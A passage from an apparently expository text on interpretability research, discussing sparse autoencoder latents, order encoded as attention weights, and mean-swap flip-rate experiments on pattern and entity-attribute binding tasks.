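The project measured how cleanly individual latents matched the variables by finding the best latent for each entity, relation, value or address and computing its F1 score. F1 combines how often the concept is present when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when the concept is present, with a maximum of 1. At the address head's output, the average F1 was 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. After the first layer had combined both heads' outputs, the average was 0.958 for values but only 0.195 for joint addresses.

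A perfect SAE for this code might score about as low as the last figure. Suppose the 1,000 addresses combine 100 entities with 10 relations, and one latent is active exactly when the entity is Alice. As a detector for "Alice lives in", this latent never misses a case but is right only one time in ten, which gives an F1 of 0.18. An additive code has no separate direction for each address, so there is no reason to expect a latent for each one. The scores for entities and relations are better evidence of a shortcoming, because those vectors exist and a linear probe reads them perfectly. One possible cause is that the SAE is allowed eight active latents for an address made of two vectors, which puts little pressure on it to use one latent for each vector.

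*Investigating Relational Composition* does not call the address a full case of Wattenberg and Viégas's "dark matter", which is reasonable because the SAEs recovered parts of the structure.

SAEs have a related weakness on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares them with older methods that search for the best set of active directions separately for every activation. An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through a fixed encoder. The SAEs failed on new combinations across a range of training-set sizes and sparsity levels, and the main difficulty was learning the right directions rather than identifying which are active. In the address network, a researcher could check whether an SAE has learned the right directions by comparing its decoder's directions with the known vectors u(e) and v(r).

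### Order stored as an amount

In the address network, each part of a fact has its own direction. *Order by Scale* reports a small attention-only transformer that uses the same directions for both items in an ordered pair and stores the order in how much of each is present:

r = αx + βy

In the sum αx + βy, x is the vector for the first item, y is the vector for the second, and α and β are unequal numbers. This is the role code Ax + By with the matrices A and B replaced by single numbers. An attention head can easily produce such a sum because its output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. If the attention weights are 0.7 on the first token and 0.3 on the second, then α is 0.7 and β is 0.3.

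Let France be (1, 0, 0), Thailand (0, 1, 0) and Japan (0, 0, 1). With these weights, France followed by Thailand is (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the reverse is (0.3, 0.7, 0). In general, the swap difference is

(αx + βy) − (αy + βx) = (α − β)(x − y)

This is (0.4, −0.4, 0) for France and Thailand, and (0.4, 0, −0.4) for France and Japan. As before, the average over all ordered pairs of countries is zero.

Squaring the differences helps less here than it does for the general role code, because every swap difference is a multiple of x − y, the ordinary difference between two countries. PCA would return the directions that distinguish countries, and a researcher would have no obvious reason to connect those directions with order.

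Sorting by role and country together gives a nonzero contrast, but it can also mislead. Comparing France first with Thailand first gives (0.55, −0.55, 0), which has the same direction as an ordinary attribute contrast between the two countries. Comparing France second with Thailand second gives (−0.05, 0.05, 0), a small vector in the opposite direction. The sign flips because France's coordinate is 0.3 when France is second but averages 0.35 when Thailand is second, since with only three countries France is then first half the time, with a weight of 0.7.

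A linear probe can still identify the ordered pair. It can score each candidate as twice the amount of the proposed first country plus the amount of the proposed second. For (0.7, 0.3, 0), France then Thailand scores 1.7, the reverse scores 1.3, and France then Japan scores 1.4. The probe can recover the order from the activation because it uses the amounts, but if a researcher records only whether France and Thailand are present, both orders look the same.

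That is a problem for the common practice of treating an SAE latent as either on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this network and found latents whose values, not just whether they were active, corresponded to different orders. In one SAE, a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first input than to the second, while 98% of the latents had correlations below 0.004 in absolute value. Rescaling that one latent swapped 49.8% of all outputs and 77.8% of those for which it was active. Rescaling a latent that is zero has no effect, so the latent must have been active in about 64% of cases.

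This result does not quite fit a sum with fixed weights, because a correlation with the difference in attention requires α and β to vary between inputs. Even with varying weights, no fixed direction in αx + βy would track that difference if the contents were random and unrelated to the weights. Perhaps some tokens attract more attention than others, or each token's vector also contains information about its position, which attention would mix in the same proportions as the contents. In either case, sorting activations by the attention weights might reveal a mean shift that exchanging the contents does not.

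### When the averaged vector has no effect

So far, whether averaging works has depended on the code, and Li and Webb found that the training data can determine which code a network learns. They trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 Small on strings of five tokens. The first three tokens follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and the network has to complete a second example of the same pattern. After "cat dog cat sun pen" the answer is "sun", and after "cat dog dog sun pen" it is "pen". The network can identify the pattern only by comparing the third token with the first two.

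Attention can make that comparison and write the result at the third token, where it becomes an ordinary property of one activation. Li and Webb averaged this activation separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, so the token vectors cancel in the difference between the means. On new prompts, they subtracted one mean and added the other at the third token in every layer. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer.

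The flip rate was near 0% for networks trained on 200 examples and 100% for those trained on 100,000 or more. But the networks trained on few examples fitted their training data and failed on new prompts. They had not learned the rule, so it is no surprise that swapping the two means had no effect.

Varying the vocabulary size provides a better test. With 100 tokens, networks solved new prompts, but the flip rate was only 5% when their accuracy first reached 95%. With 500 or more tokens, it was close to 100%. The small-vocabulary networks must have used some information about the rule to answer correctly. Li and Webb think they relied on simple statistics of the tokens. The low flip rate could also mean that the networks made the comparison at a later token, which the intervention does not reach. Or they could have marked the rule at the third token in a different direction for each token,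 so that the marks canceled in the mean.

When Li and Webb continued training the same networks well after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. Increasing the number of rules from two to ten, with the same 100 tokens, also raised it from 5% to 95%. With 50 tokens, the flip rate when accuracy converged was 0% for the full network and 96% for a smaller one with two layers and about half a million parameters. The full network had solved the task in a way that this average does not capture, so a researcher who tested only that network might wrongly conclude that it had no information about the rule.

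In another experiment, Li and Webb tied some tokens to one role, so that they appeared only as A or only as B during training. When all tokens were tied, a token's identity was enough to determine its role. Accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near its ceiling regardless of how many tokens were tied, while the flip rate fell from 98% with no tied tokens to near 0% with all of them tied. But Li and Webb measured the flip rate on different prompts, with the roles reversed so that tokens trained as A appeared as B. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained entirely on tied tokens could not solve such prompts even without an intervention. Part of the fall may therefore reflect how the networks handle unfamiliar input, a complication the vocabulary experiment doesn't have.

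### Pairs of entities and attributes

Li and Webb then trained networks on a binding task. Each text lists two entities with their attributes and then repeats one entity, whose attribute the networks must give. For "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". The pairings change from text to text, so the networks cannot memorise them.

This time they averaged the activation at the final token, separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. They estimated the two means on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. Swapping the means made the network give the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases, so the vector does not depend on particular names. It has the same role as Feng and Steinhardt's Δ, except that it marks the question instead of the pairs in the passage.

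They also swapped whole pairs, which leaves the assignment unchanged. They then copied the final-token output of one head at a time from one version of the text to the other. For two heads in the first layer, this made the network answer with the wrong pair's attribute, as expected if these heads record which pair the question is about. Each attribute directly follows its entity in these texts, so the assignment can always be inferred from the order, and the experiment cannot show whether the heads record anything beyond order.

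The flip rate again depended on the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and near its ceiling with every larger vocabulary. It was 44% when each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute. Knowing a token's role is still not enough to tell which attribute belongs to which entity, so a network that answers correctly has to use the pairing. The caution about reversed prompts may apply to the 44% figure too.

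Finally, Li and Webb removed attention. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) receives all the tokens at once as one long vector and transforms it step by step. On the ABA and ABB patterns, exchanging the means flipped every answer in all five training runs, and the MLP trained on entities and attributes also reached 100%. The means could not have supplied particular answers, because they were averages over many tokens and the test prompts used new combinations or held-out entities. But an MLP has no separate activation for each token, so Li and Webb had to add the vector to its entire internal state, which makes the intervention less specific than in a transformer. They consider it an open question how the MLP implements the mechanism. A transformer can compare marks on two tokens through attention, and an MLP must do something else. Since exchanging averaged vectors has the same effect in both,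 a successful exchange does not identify the circuit that uses the vector.
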